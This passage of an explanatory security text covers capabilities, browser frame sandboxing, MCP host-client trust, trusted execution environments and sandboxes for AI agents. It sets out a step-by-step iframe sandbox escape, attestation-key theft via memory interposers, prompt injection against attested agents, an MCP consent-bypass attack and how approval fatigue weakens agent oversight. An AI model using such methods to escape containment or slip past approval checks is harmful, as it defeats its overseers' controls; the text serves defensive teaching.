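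In a capability system, Tymshare's staff would install the compiler with a single capability, for writing to STAT. A user who wanted debugging output would supply a second capability, for the file that should receive it. The compiler would write statistics through its own capability and debugging output through the user's. To overwrite BILL, a user would have to supply a capability for it, which the user doesn't have. Typing the file's name wouldn't work, because the compiler would no longer accept names. STAT is safe for the same reason, and the compiler doesn't need a list of forbidden files.

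Unix programs can do something similar with file descriptors, the references to open files that the shell passes to `cat`. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* describe a launcher that opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. If the launcher has only the user's authority, it fails to open BILL before the compiler receives anything, but if it has an administrator's authority, it becomes the confused deputy instead of the compiler.

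Capabilities don't prevent every confusion. A badly written compiler could still send debugging output through its STAT capability. Miller and colleagues compare capabilities to keys and warn that a program can still misuse its authority if it tries every key on its ring until one opens the door. A program can also grant access based on plain text. If the invoicing service's database actor holds a capability for all invoices and accepts any invoice number, Dana can still obtain the rival's invoice. To prevent this, the service has to give Dana a narrower capability.

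### How this differs from access-control lists

An access-control list belongs to a resource and records what each user may do with it. Ordinary file permissions work this way. Lampson described access rights as a table with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each resource. An access-control list is one column of the table, and a list of a subject's capabilities is one row. Many people concluded that access-control lists and capabilities were equivalent.

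Miller and colleagues call this the Equivalence Myth. The table shows who has access at one moment, but not how a program selects a permission when it acts, or how permissions change over time. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) later proved that access control and object capabilities are fundamentally different, and gave the first formal definition of a program free of confused-deputy attacks.

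| | Access-control lists | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| How a program identifies a resource | By a name, separate from the permission | By the capability itself |
| Which permission a request uses | Any that the system finds for the user | The one the program selects |
| Who holds permissions in practice | User accounts | Individual running components |
| Who can change access | Anyone allowed to edit the resource's list | A component can pass on what it holds |
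| What a component needs to share access | Depends on the system | References to both the resource and the recipient |

Who holds permissions affects how easily a system can apply least privilege. Under access-control lists, all of a user's programs usually run under one account, so a Solitaire game can search the user's email. Giving every running program its own account would be awkward, because usually only an administrator can create accounts, and someone would have to keep all the lists up to date. With capabilities, a program can start another program and give it only the references it needs.

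Access-control lists make it easier to find out who can open a particular file, because the list is stored with the file. Capabilities are spread across the components that hold them, so answering the same question means tracing references through the system. Miller and colleagues say access-control lists appeal to administrators because they can list subjects they know and can reason about, such as people.

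### Taking access back and passing it on

Miller and colleagues argue that access granted through a capability can be revocable, though they accept that nobody else can remove the capability itself from Bob once he holds it. Critics have long objected to this limit, because an administrator can remove Bob from an access-control list.

Suppose Alice wants to lend Bob access to a calendar. She creates a forwarder, which passes every message it receives to the calendar, and gives Bob a capability for the forwarder rather than for the calendar itself. She keeps a separate capability that switches the forwarder off. When she uses it, Bob still holds his capability, but his messages no longer reach the calendar. If Bob has shared his access with Ted, Ted loses it at the same time. Redell described this method in 1974. Long chains of forwarders could slow a system down, but the capability-based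 operating systems KeyKOS and EROS reduce the delay by recording where each chain leads.

The reply works only if Alice plans ahead. If she gives Bob a direct capability for the calendar, she can't put a forwarder in front of it afterwards. An administrator with an access-control list doesn't need to prepare.

In an object-capability system, Alice can send a capability to Bob only if she already has a reference to him. This answers the other standard objection, in which critics argued that no one can keep access within a group if anyone who holds a capability can copy it to anyone else. They would be right if capabilities worked like physical keys, which people can hand to whomever they meet. But if no chain of references leads from Alice to Bob, the capability can't reach him. To confine a program, its creator therefore starts it without any references that lead outside.

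Boebert had made a more technical argument in 1984. Suppose Alice works with public data and Bob with secrets. Bob may read a public file but not write to it, since he could leak secrets that way. Alice has a capability to write to the file, and she stores a copy of that capability in it. Bob reads the file, obtains the capability and can now copy secrets into the file.

According to Miller and colleagues, this attack works only if a system treats capabilities as ordinary data. Erlang's process identifiers have this weakness because a program can rebuild one from text. KeyKOS, EROS and E keep capabilities and data separate, so a system can let Bob read the public file's data without letting him take capabilities from it. Researchers have formally verified that systems with separate controls on capabilities and data can enforce confinement.

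Even then, Alice can help Bob without giving him a capability. If they can exchange messages, Bob can send her requests, and she can carry them out and return the results. Access-control lists have the same limitation. To prevent this kind of sharing, the system has to restrict both communication between Alice and Bob and the transfer of permissions.

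## How do browsers isolate pages and embedded frames?

A browser runs code from many websites at once, often several on the same page. It protects the computer with the same kinds of processes and system-call filters that confine other untrusted code. It must also protect websites from one another, since a user may be logged in to a bank in one tab while running a stranger's game in another.

### Origins and frames

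Browsers separate websites by origin, the combination of scheme, host name and port in a web address. Under the same-origin policy, a script can read or change a document only if that document has the same origin as the page the script runs in. *Securing Frame Communication in Browsers* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) gives the example of a script that copies the password from the first form in another window. The browser allows this only if both windows show pages from the same origin.

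| Address | Same origin as `https://shop.example/cart`? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `https://shop.example/checkout` | Yes | Only the path differs |
| `https://shop.example:443/cart` | Yes | 443 is the standard port for https |
| `http://shop.example/cart` | No | Different scheme |
| `https://pay.shop.example/cart` | No | Different host name |
| `https://shop.example:8443/cart` | No | Different port |

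Pages can still load many kinds of file from other origins, including images and scripts. A script loaded this way runs with the origin and full authority of the page that includes it, whichever server it came from. The review site Yelp, for example, included a script from Google to show restaurants on a map. The script only needed to draw the map, but Barth and colleagues pointed out that it could also have changed Yelp's reviews or stolen its customers' information.

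An iframe gives outside content less authority. It is a rectangle in a page (the embedding page) that shows a separate document with its own origin. If Yelp had put the map in an iframe, Google's scripts couldn't have read Yelp's page or drawn outside the rectangle. Yelp chose the script version because it wanted to place markers on the map and show a review when a user clicked one.

In 1999, Georgi Guninski noticed that any frame could send any other frame to a new address, even in another window. CitiBank's login page had its password field in a frame, so an attacker's page could replace that field with an identical one that sent the password to the attacker, while the address bar still showed the bank's address. Barth and colleagues worked with browser makers to spread a stricter rule, under which a frame can navigate only the frames nested inside it. A frame can already draw over its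 nested frames, so letting it navigate them gives an attacker little new power. However, browsers often exempted the top-level page from the rule, so a frame could still redirect the whole window.

### The sandbox attribute

The iframe's `sandbox` attribute removes this permission and others. If the attribute is empty, the browser blocks scripts, forms, pop-ups and navigation of the top-level page. It also gives the document an opaque origin, which matches no other origin, so the document can't use any site's cookies or stored data, including its own site's. The embedding page can restore permissions one at a time by adding tokens to the attribute.

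| Token | What the framed document can do again |
|---|---|
| `allow-scripts` | Run scripts and start features such as video automatically |
| `allow-forms` | Submit forms |
| `allow-popups` | Open new windows |
| `allow-top-navigation` | Send the top-level page to another address |
| `allow-same-origin` | Keep its real origin, with that origin's cookies and storage |

In *Play safely in sandboxed IFrames*, West works out which permissions a sandboxed frame needs to run Twitter's "Tweet" button. The button needs scripts to respond to a click, a pop-up for writing the tweet, a form to submit it, and Twitter's origin so that the user is logged in. It doesn't need to navigate the page around it, so West leaves out the token that would allow this. The form is in the pop-up, but the frame still needs `allow-forms` because windows opened from a sandbox inherit its restrictions. According to Chromium's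 *The sandbox policy*, the browser combines inherited policies so that the result can only become stricter.

### How a frame can remove its own sandbox

Two of these tokens, `allow-scripts` and `allow-same-origin`, can together defeat the sandbox. Suppose a shop lets sellers upload product descriptions as HTML and serves them from its own address. A product page at `https://shop.example/item/7` shows one in a frame with both tokens.

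1. The browser loads the seller's document. Its scripts run, and it keeps its real origin, `https://shop.example`, which is also the embedding page's origin.
2. A script in the frame accesses the embedding page's document. The same-origin policy allows this because the origins match.
3. The script finds the iframe element that contains it and removes the `sandbox` attribute.
4. The current document keeps the restrictions it had when it loaded, so the script reloads the frame.
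5. The browser applies the frame's new policy to the new document. The attribute is gone, so the document runs without restrictions.

The seller's script can already do serious damage at step 2, when it can read and change the shop's page. That step fails without `allow-same-origin`. It also fails if the framed document comes from a different origin than the page embedding it, so other websites can safely give the Tweet button both tokens.

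Sites therefore often serve untrusted content from a separate domain. This also helps if an attacker persuades a user to open an uploaded file directly in a tab. Without an iframe, there is no `sandbox` attribute, so a file at `shop.example` would run with the shop's origin. The server could send a sandbox policy with the file, but would have to do so for every upload.

A subdomain such as `uploads.shop.example` is a different origin from the main site, but the two can share cookies. *Safe Content Frame*, assistant-ui's component for chat interfaces, avoids this by using a domain on the Public Suffix List. Browsers use that list to decide where one owner's domain ends and another's begins, so they treat each subdomain of a listed domain as a separate site.

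### Messages between frames

Isolated pages sometimes need to cooperate, as Yelp and the map did. A script can use the browser function `postMessage` to send data to another window or frame, whatever its origin. The receiver gets the data, the sender's origin and a reference to the sender's window. The browser supplies the origin, so the sender can't fake it.

The receiver still has to check the sender's origin. Suppose a shop's page changes the delivery address whenever its checkout frame sends a new one. An attacker's page can open the shop in another window and send it the same kind of message. If the shop's script doesn't check the origin, the script becomes a confused deputy and changes the address using the customer's logged-in session.

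Senders can also expose messages to the wrong site. In the original design, a script addressed a message to a frame, whatever document the frame contained. Barth and colleagues showed that an attacker could navigate the frame to their own site just before the message arrived and receive it. They proposed that the sender also name an origin, and that the browser deliver the message only if the frame's current document has that origin. The HTML 5 working group accepted the change, and Firefox 3, Safari and Internet Explorer 8 adopted it. A sender can still write `*` to accept any origin, which allows the same attack.

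Opaque origins complicate both checks. Messages from any frame with an opaque origin arrive with the origin `"null"`, so the receiver must also check which window sent them. A script sending a message to such a frame has no origin to name and has to use `*`. Even a correct check only identifies the sender. If the receiver inserts the message into its page as HTML, a hostile sender may be able to run scripts there.

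### Clickjacking

In clickjacking, the embedding page is the attacker. A browser stops a frame from drawing outside its rectangle, but the embedding page can draw over the frame or make it transparent. An attacker could put a "Play" button on a page and place a transparent frame over it, with a shop's "Confirm order" button in the same spot. A user who tries to play the video clicks the shop's button instead. If the browser sent the user's cookies when it loaded the framed page, the shop accepts the order.

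The attacker hasn't read the shop's page or sent it a message, so neither the same-origin policy nor an origin check prevents this attack. The `sandbox` attribute doesn't help either, because the attacker writes the embedding page. The shop has to block its page from being displayed in the attacker's frame. Microsoft's *Rely on Declarative Security Features in the Browser* (2010) lists a setting for this in Internet Explorer 8 and later.

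Servers can now use the `frame-ancestors` rule to control which pages may embed theirs. The rule is part of Content Security Policy, a set of rules sent with a page that also limits what the page can load and where it can connect. Setting `frame-ancestors 'none'` stops every page from embedding the shop's page, while `frame-ancestors https://partner.example` lets only that partner embed it.

### Separate processes for separate sites

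For years, browsers enforced the same-origin policy mainly through checks inside shared processes. Chrome ran web content in renderer processes with few privileges, which protected the computer from a hostile website. But a page and its frames could share a renderer even if they came from different sites, so the sites depended on the renderer's own code to protect them from each other.

Researchers showed that a page's JavaScript could use Spectre to read other data in the same process, so it was no longer safe for different sites to share one. An attacker could embed a victim's site in a frame, which brought the site's data into the attacker's process, and then read it from memory. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Chrome responded by limiting each renderer process to one site. A frame from another site now runs in a different process from the page that embeds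 it.

Chrome's browser process, which is more privileged than the renderers, acts as a broker that controls access to cookies and other stored data. It checks each request against the site assigned to the renderer, so an attacker who fully takes over a renderer can't get a bank's cookies by pretending to be the bank. The browser also tries to keep other sites' HTML, XML and JSON files out of the renderer, but only when it can confirm the file type. Images, stylesheets and scripts still get in, because pages are allowed to include them from other sites.

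The change took almost 450,000 lines of code. Reis and colleagues measured 9% to 13% more memory use in practice and less than 2.25% more page-load latency. They limited the overhead partly by letting frames from the same site share a process and keeping a spare process ready. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Chrome 67 turned the feature on for all sites on desktop computers, while Chrome 77 on Android covered only sites that users log in to. When Firefox began its rollout, The Hacker News (2021) quoted Mozilla's Anny Gakhokidze as saying that separate operating-system processes were the only way to provide the necessary memory protection.

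A site is broader than an origin and consists of only the scheme and the registered domain, so `https://bar.foo.example.com:8000` belongs to the site `https://example.com`. Reis and colleagues chose to isolate sites because up to 13.4% of page loads used an old feature that lets a running page change its origin. As a result, the shop and `uploads.shop.example` can share a process, which is another reason to put untrusted files on a separate registered domain.

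### A comment widget in a shop page

Suppose a shop at `https://shop.example` wants to show comments under its products, and another company offers a widget at `https://comments.example`. The easiest way to install it might be as a script. But if an attacker then broke into the comment company's server, they could change the script and collect everything customers typed into the shop's pages that included it. The shop uses a frame instead:

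```
<iframe id="comments"
        src="https://comments.example/widget?product=812"
        sandbox="allow-scripts allow-forms allow-same-origin"></iframe>
```

The widget needs scripts to load comments and forms to submit them. It also needs its own origin to keep commenters logged in, if the browser still allows cookies in embedded frames. Combining `allow-scripts` and `allow-same-origin` is safe here because the widget and the page embedding it have different origins. The widget can't open windows or send the customer to a fake shop.

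The shop also needs to know how tall the widget is so that it can make room for it. Its page accepts one kind of message:

```
const frame = document.getElementById("comments");
window.addEventListener("message", (e) => {
  if (e.origin !== "https://comments.example") return;
  if (e.source !== frame.contentWindow) return;
  const height = Number(e.data);
  if (height > 0 && height < 3000) frame.style.height = height + "px";
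});
```

A compromised widget could send an absurd height, but nothing else it sends will have any effect. The comment company sends `frame-ancestors https://shop.example`, so that no other site can embed the widget and trick a customer into deleting a comment. In desktop Chrome, the widget also runs in its own process, away from the shop's data.

Strangers write the comments. If the widget inserts one as HTML without removing scripts, the commenter's code can act as anyone who reads the comment. West suggests showing user comments in a frame with an empty `sandbox` attribute, which stops all scripts in the frame from running.

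The shop still can't control what appears inside the widget's rectangle. Using only the permissions the shop gave it, a compromised widget could show a message that the customer's session has expired, with a form for entering their shop password. The form would send the password to the attacker. The address bar would still show `shop.example`, because browsers display only the top-level page's address.

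### Frames in AI chat products

AI chat products use the same browser mechanisms to display interfaces from outside companies. Many do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Programs called MCP servers offer these tools. An extension called MCP Apps lets a tool supply an HTML interface, called a view, that appears in the conversation. For example, a sales tool might show a chart that the user can filter.

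OpenAI, Anthropic and the developers of the earlier MCP-UI project proposed the MCP Apps extension in November 2025. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps* (2025) explains that they started with HTML in sandboxed iframes partly because every browser supports them and their security is well understood. The official version followed in January 2026. By April, according to AAIF's *MCP Apps* (2026), it was available in Claude, ChatGPT, VS Code, Cursor and several other products.

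The chat application is the host, and the view is the guest. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* states that a view can't access the host's document, cookies or storage, and communicates with the host only through `postMessage`. The tool's developer lists the domains the view needs for data, files and nested frames, and the host turns the list into a Content Security Policy. If the developer lists no domains, the view can't connect to any outside server. This is a form of egress control, but a malicious developer could list their own server, so the host needs to review the list.

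Barthelet (2026), in *Why MCP and ChatGPT Apps Use Double Iframes*, noticed that ChatGPT puts each view in an iframe inside another iframe, and worked out why simpler designs fall short:

- If ChatGPT inserted the view's HTML into an ordinary frame, the view would have ChatGPT's origin and security policy. The policy would block its scripts, and relaxing the policy would let them read ChatGPT's stored data.
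- A sandboxed frame with an opaque origin would protect that data, but the view would have no cookies or storage of its own.
- If the view came from its developer's server, it would have a suitable origin, but ChatGPT would have to approve a new domain for every app.

ChatGPT and Claude therefore load a small, reusable page from a dedicated domain, and that page puts the view in a second frame. Each app gets its own subdomain, so one app can't read another's storage. Claude derives the subdomain from a hash of the MCP server's address, as the code in Model Context Protocol's *CSP and CORS* shows.

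*I Reverse Engineered ChatGPT Apps Iframe Sandbox* (Casas) lists `allow-scripts`, `allow-same-origin`, and different origins for the host and the sandbox among the specification's requirements. A view that shares an origin with the small outer frame around it may be able to take over that frame. But it would gain little, because the frame has none of the host's data and neither can reach the chat page. The host should treat every message from the outer frame as if the view had sent it.

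A2UI, a system for building interfaces that agents can update, instead gives its outer frame the host's own origin. The inner frame must therefore never receive `allow-same-origin`, so views can't use cookies or storage. A2UI's documentation warns that any frame with both `allow-scripts` and `allow-same-origin` can escape the sandbox, but this is true only if the frame shares an origin with the page that embeds it. The documentation also says that omitting `allow-popups` prevents leaks, yet its recommended settings include that token.

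Anthropic uses similar isolation for artifacts, the web pages that Claude writes. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Artifacts* reports that each web-hosted artifact has its own origin, can connect only to that origin, and can be embedded only in pages on that origin or Claude's sites. The firm built an artifact that tried to send data to an outside server in five ways, and the browser blocked all five. Artifacts can show live data from a viewer's connected accounts, but Anthropic says claude.ai makes those requests itself after the viewer approves, so the page never receives credentials.

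A site can limit a framed page's network access without hosting the page on a separate domain. Willison (2026), in *Can JavaScript Escape a CSP Meta Tag Inside an Iframe?*, tested content security policies written at the top of the framed page. In Chromium and Firefox, scripts in a frame sandboxed with only `allow-scripts` couldn't remove the policies.

Nested frames can weaken these limits. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* explains that ChatGPT blocks them by default. If a developer enables one, the page inside it follows its own network policy rather than the view's. The view could then pass the user's data to that page with `postMessage`, and the page could send it to a server the view isn't allowed to contact.

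A view can also ask the host to call a tool, add a message to the conversation or change the text in the model's context. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps* (2026), hosts can require the user's approval before a view calls a tool, but they don't have to. The host can tell which view sent a piece of text by checking the message's source. But once the text is in the model's context, the browser no longer keeps it separate from the user's instructions. An agent that reads a whole web page may also take in text from every frame on it.

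## Who is protected from whom across a host-client boundary?

The frame around a comment widget protects the shop's page from the widget but not the widget from the shop, whose page can cover the widget, remove it or load an imitation in its place. Every sandbox works in one direction like this, protecting what is outside from what is inside.

Distrust can run in at least four directions. A server has to check what its clients (the browsers and other programs that connect to it) send. A client has to limit the code that a server sends back. A host has to guard against its guests, and a guest may need protection from its host. Sandboxes help with downloaded code and guests, but they can't help a server recognise a false request or protect a guest from the machine it runs on.

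### A price sent by the browser

Suppose a shop sells a kettle for €40. When a customer clicks "Buy", a script in the page sends the shop's server this request:

```
POST /order
{"item": 812, "quantity": 1, "price": 40.00}
```

The server multiplies the price by the quantity and charges the customer's card. The script rejects any quantity below 1 and always fills in the right price, so the shop's tests pass. But if a customer opens the browser's developer tools, changes the price to 0.40 and sends the request again, the server charges 40 cents and the warehouse ships the kettle.

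No sandbox would have prevented this order. The browser's sandbox protects the customer's computer from the shop's script, but it doesn't restrain the customer, who controls the browser. A sandbox around the server process would have let the order through, because that process has to be able to record orders.

The server should ignore the price in the request and look up the price in the shop's database. It also has to repeat the script's other checks, since a quantity of -1 might otherwise produce a refund. If the shop has promised a price for an hour, the server can sign a quote containing the item, the price and the expiry time, then verify the signature when the browser returns the quote. Checks in the browser can still point out typing mistakes quickly, but they don't protect the shop.

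The shop's server cannot instead rely on checking that a request came from the shop's own, unmodified page. The page would have to prove this with a secret, and a user who controls the browser can read any secret the page holds. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the same difficulty with Claude Cowork, a desktop agent whose requests look to Anthropic's servers like those from any other program.

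Even a careful server can't verify that a customer wanted an order, only that the account is allowed to place it. A malicious browser extension could order ten kettles at the correct price, and the order would pass every check.

### Downloaded code and paying guests

When the browser runs the shop's script, the customer is the one at risk. The browser's sandbox and same-origin policy don't protect anything the customer types into the shop's page, because the script is supposed to read it.

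They also can't guarantee that the server sends everyone the same code. A website for private notes might promise to encrypt them in the browser so that the company can't read them. But the company's server supplies the encryption script, and it could send one customer a version that also uploads the key. The sandbox would allow this, since the script would only be contacting its own server. Remote tools for AI agents have a similar weakness. Anthropic notes that they can change at any time after the user has approved them, whereas a user can read the code of a locally installed tool and pin its version.

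A cloud provider has to protect its host machines from guests belonging to thousands of customers. Anthropic has the same problem when Claude runs code on claude.ai, and it uses gVisor there mainly to protect its infrastructure and isolate customers from one another. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, runs on the user's computer, so its sandbox has to protect the user's files.

Even a strong sandbox does not protect the customer from the provider that runs it. An administrator who controls the host can read an ordinary guest's memory, copy its keys or change its results.

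### The malicious-host problem

In the 1990s, researchers worked on mobile agents, programs that would travel between machines and do errands for their owners. An agent might visit several airlines' machines, compare fares and buy a ticket. Most researchers worked on protecting the machine from the agent. Each airline could sandbox the agent, but the agent had no defence against an airline that read its spending limit or deleted a competitor's offer. Yee (1997), in *A Sanctuary for Mobile Agents*, observed that a malicious machine could access an agent's entire internal state, so the agent could not keep cryptographic keys secret.

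Sander and Tschudin (1998), in *Protecting Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts*, set out the general belief that only tamper-resistant hardware could keep a mobile program's computation private. They challenged it with a method for computing with encrypted functions. Suppose Alice wants a host to calculate 3*x* + 5 for its own number *x*, without revealing the 3 or the 5. She uses an encryption scheme that lets anyone add two encrypted numbers, or multiply an encrypted number by an ordinary one, without decrypting them. If E(3) means "3, encrypted", the calculation for *x* = 4 goes like this:

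```
Alice sends            E(3) and E(5)
the host multiplies    4 × E(3) = E(12)
the host adds          E(12) + E(5) = E(17)
Alice decrypts         17
```

The host has done all the work without learning Alice's numbers. The method also works for other polynomials, because the host can calculate *x*² or *x*³ itself. But most programs aren't polynomials, and only Alice can read the answer, so an agent couldn't use the answer to choose a ticket while still on the airline's machine. Later schemes can compute any function on encrypted data, though much more slowly than on unencrypted data. Encryption also doesn't stop the host from supplying a false *x*, running the program many times with different inputs, or deleting it.

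### Trusted execution environments

The hardware approach is now common in cloud computing. A processor's trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps a guest's code and data separate from the host's operating system and administrators. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines and encrypt their memory so that the host can't read it. Nvidia's H100 graphics processor offers similar protection for AI models running on it.

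The guest's owner also needs to know that the guest is really running in a TEE, since a dishonest host could run it in an ordinary virtual machine and lie. Remote attestation provides evidence of this. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, describe its main elements, which a customer could use as follows:

1. The customer calculates a measurement of the guest, a short fingerprint of its code and starting state.
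2. The host starts the guest, and the TEE measures what it has loaded.
3. The customer sends a random number, so that the host can't reuse an old report.
4. The TEE produces a report containing the measurement and the random number, signed with a secret attestation key.
5. The customer checks that the manufacturer has certified the key and that the measurement matches. Only then does the customer send the guest any passwords or private data, over a connection tied to the report.

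A valid attestation report is evidence that a genuine processor loaded a particular program. It doesn't show that the program is free of bugs or that its inputs are trustworthy, and it doesn't stop the host from switching the guest off. The Agentic AI Foundation similarly says that when TEEs are used to check agents' tool calls, attestation can show that a certain policy was in force, but not that it was the right policy.

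A prompt injection can also manipulate an attested agent, because the malicious text changes what the agent does without changing the program the TEE measured. Duddu and colleagues therefore consider a TEE alone insufficient for agents. Their system adds a monitor inside the TEE that compares each tool call with a list derived from the user's prompt and blocks calls that don't match. Their threat model excludes attacks by anyone with physical access to the machine.

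### Attacks on the memory bus

In 2025, three groups of attacks showed how much that exclusion matters. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board inserted between a memory module and its slot. Intel says WireTap recorded the encrypted data passing through it, while Battering RAM made different addresses lead to the same place in memory, which let the attacker read and write protected data. The Battering RAM interposer cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack.

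The third, TEE.fail, extended WireTap to newer processors with DDR5 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, say hobbyists could build the equipment for under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such an attack. TEE.fail works because these processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. Intel's earlier design for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it could encrypt only 512 MB, and Intel wanted to protect up to 1 TB.

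To sign an attestation report, Intel's software uses a secret number that is different for each signature. It processes the number a few bits at a time, and each group of bits determines which entry it reads from a table in memory. The attackers record the encrypted form of every entry as the software fills the table. When the software later reads an entry, they recognise its encrypted form and learn the corresponding bits. Once they know the whole number, they can calculate the attestation key from that single signature.

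With that key, the attackers could sign a report for any program on any machine, including one without a TEE. They also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own, and ran AI workloads without protection while the checks still passed. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel. A dishonest host already has that control, but a burglar would have to gain it.

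Intel's statement on *TEE.fail* (2025) says that such physical attacks remain outside the protection it offers, and AMD takes the same position. Intel told the researchers that it can't fix the encryption with an update to existing processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that machines in well-guarded data centres are harder to attack, since someone has to install the interposer. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes proving that a confidential virtual machine runs in a known data centre. This is a reasonable defence against a stranger with a machine at home, but it means trusting the data centre's operator again, at least to control who can open the machines.

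Guarding the hardware can't stop every attack on attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a way to use only software to extract the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

### Four meanings of "host"

People use "host" for several things that appear in the same systems:

| Meaning | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Guest programs or virtual machines | A laptop running a container |
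| Web server | Files and services at an address | The computer behind `shop.example` |
| Embedding page | Frames | The shop page around the comment widget |
| Application in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connections to tools and data, and the model's context | A chat application or code editor |

One program can fit more than one row. A chat application that displays a tool's interface is an MCP host and also provides the embedding page, where the frame protects the application from the tool's interface. The application is also a guest on the user's laptop, so a sandbox around it protects the laptop from the application.

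### Host, client and server in the Model Context Protocol

In MCP, the host is the application the user sees. It creates one client for each MCP server it connects to, and that client handles messages to and from the server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the current specification, makes the host responsible for permissions and for keeping servers apart. A server shouldn't be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. But the host and its clients share one process in this design, so the separation between clients depends on the application's own code.

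The specification gives each side reasons to be careful:

| Relation | What not to trust | Main defence | Does a process sandbox cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server towards client | Tool inputs, the client's stated name, access tokens issued for other services | Validation and permission checks on every call | No |
| Host towards a local server | Its start-up command and its code | User consent and a sandbox | Yes, for files, network and system calls |
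| Client towards any server | Tool descriptions, results, web addresses | Treating them as untrusted, checking addresses | Only partly, by blocking some network destinations |
| Server towards host | How the host will use the data it receives | Sending only what the task needs | No |

MCP servers have the same problem with clients as the shop does. The protocol has had no sessions since July 2026, so a server that needs to remember a shopping basket returns an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model includes in later calls. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) warns that on a server with user accounts, this identifier is "a name, not a capability." The server has to check on every call that the basket belongs to the caller, as with the invoice that Dana could open by changing a number. It can't rely on the client's stated name for this check, because the name is self-reported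 and unverified, according to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026).

An MCP server can also become a confused deputy. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a server that connects many clients to an outside service, such as a calendar, under a single identity. A user approves access once, and the calendar service records this in a cookie. An attacker then registers a new client with a reply address they control and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the calendar service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the attacker receives a code that grants access to the calendar. A process sandbox wouldn't have stopped this attack. The MCP server should have obtained the user's consent separately for each client.

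In the other direction, a malicious server can give a client a sign-in address that points into the client's internal network, for example to a service that supplies cloud credentials. The client may be able to reach that service even though the attacker can't. Egress control helps here if it blocks internal destinations.

Process sandboxes are most useful for local MCP servers, programs that users download and run. Without a sandbox, such a program has the same privileges as the application that starts it. Model Context Protocol recommends showing the user the exact start-up command and limiting the program's access to files and the network. Applications don't always do this. Anthropic originally ran local servers inside Cowork's virtual machine, but moved them out because they were hard to audit there, broke when the virtual machine was updated, and sometimes needed databases on the user's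 computer. Anthropic now treats them like any other software the user chooses to install.

Even a well-sandboxed local server needs enough authority to do its job. An email server must hold the user's email credentials and connect to the mail provider. If the model sends it a tool call to forward a contract to a stranger, the sandbox cannot distinguish a request from the user from an instruction the model found in a web page.

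## What do sandboxes for AI agents enclose, and how well do they hold?

An AI agent has several parts, and most products put only some of them in a sandbox. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent on her laptop to fix a failing test. The agent consists of:

- the model, which usually runs on an AI company's servers;
- the loop, an ordinary program on her laptop that sends text to the model, carries out the tool calls, adds the results to the text and calls the model again;
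- the tools, which are the operations the loop offers the model, such as editing a file or running a shell command;
- the commands, separate programs that a tool starts, such as the test suite;
- the credentials on her laptop, such as the keys to her company's cloud account;
- the content the model reads, including her request, the project's files, error messages and web pages.

A sandbox around the commands can stop the test suite from overwriting her photos, but it has no effect on a tool that the loop carries out itself. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* says that the sandbox in Claude Code covers shell commands and any programs they start. Claude Code relies on permission rules, which it checks itself, for MCP servers and the tools that read and edit files. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a similar division for Codex, the company's coding agent, where the sandbox limits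 local commands, while MCP servers, connected apps and browser tools have their own controls.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally relied on its users for protection. It could read files freely but had to ask them before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number of prompts grew.

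A reviewer can approve nearly every request without being careless, because most requests may be harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that when OpenAI had a separate AI agent review Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox, the reviewer approved about 99% of them. But a person who has clicked "allow" on ninety harmless requests is likely to click it on a harmful one that comes next.

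Frequent prompts also push people to remove the protection. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's use, Trębacz and colleagues found that 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted the user for approval. Some users responded by switching to a mode with no sandbox. A sizable minority at OpenAI had told Codex to run any command that began with `python` outside the sandbox. Python can start any other program, so this exception lets Codex run almost anything outside the sandbox. One person's settings always allowed a command that launches a second Codex without a sandbox or approvals.

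A sandbox can replace many of these prompts with a fixed limit. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code cut the number of prompts by 84%, but this figure doesn't measure how many attacks it prevented. Users are safer only if the limits contain the commands they no longer review.

Anthropic also found that experienced users auto-approved actions about twice as often as new users but interrupted the agent more often while it was working. They had stopped checking each step and were watching for signs that the agent had gone off course. Anthropic expects this monitoring to get harder as agents write more complicated commands and users run several agents at once.

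### Three designs at Anthropic

In May 2026, Anthropic described how it contains Claude in three products. On claude.ai, Claude's code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the container's files last for only one session. This leaves little for a misbehaving agent to damage, but Claude also can't work in the user's own folders.

Claude Code works on the user's own computer, so its sandbox uses features of the operating system: Seatbelt on macOS, and a tool called bubblewrap on Linux. Commands can write only inside the workspace, the project folder the user has opened, and can contact only network addresses the user has allowed. They can read almost everything, including, by default, the files where developers often keep cloud credentials and the keys for logging in to other machines. To block these files, users have to list them.

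Claude Code can also run commands outside its sandbox. If a command fails because of the restrictions, Claude may ask to run it again without them, which requires the user's approval. Administrators can disable this option. Where it is enabled, it brings back the kind of prompt that people approved 93% of the time.

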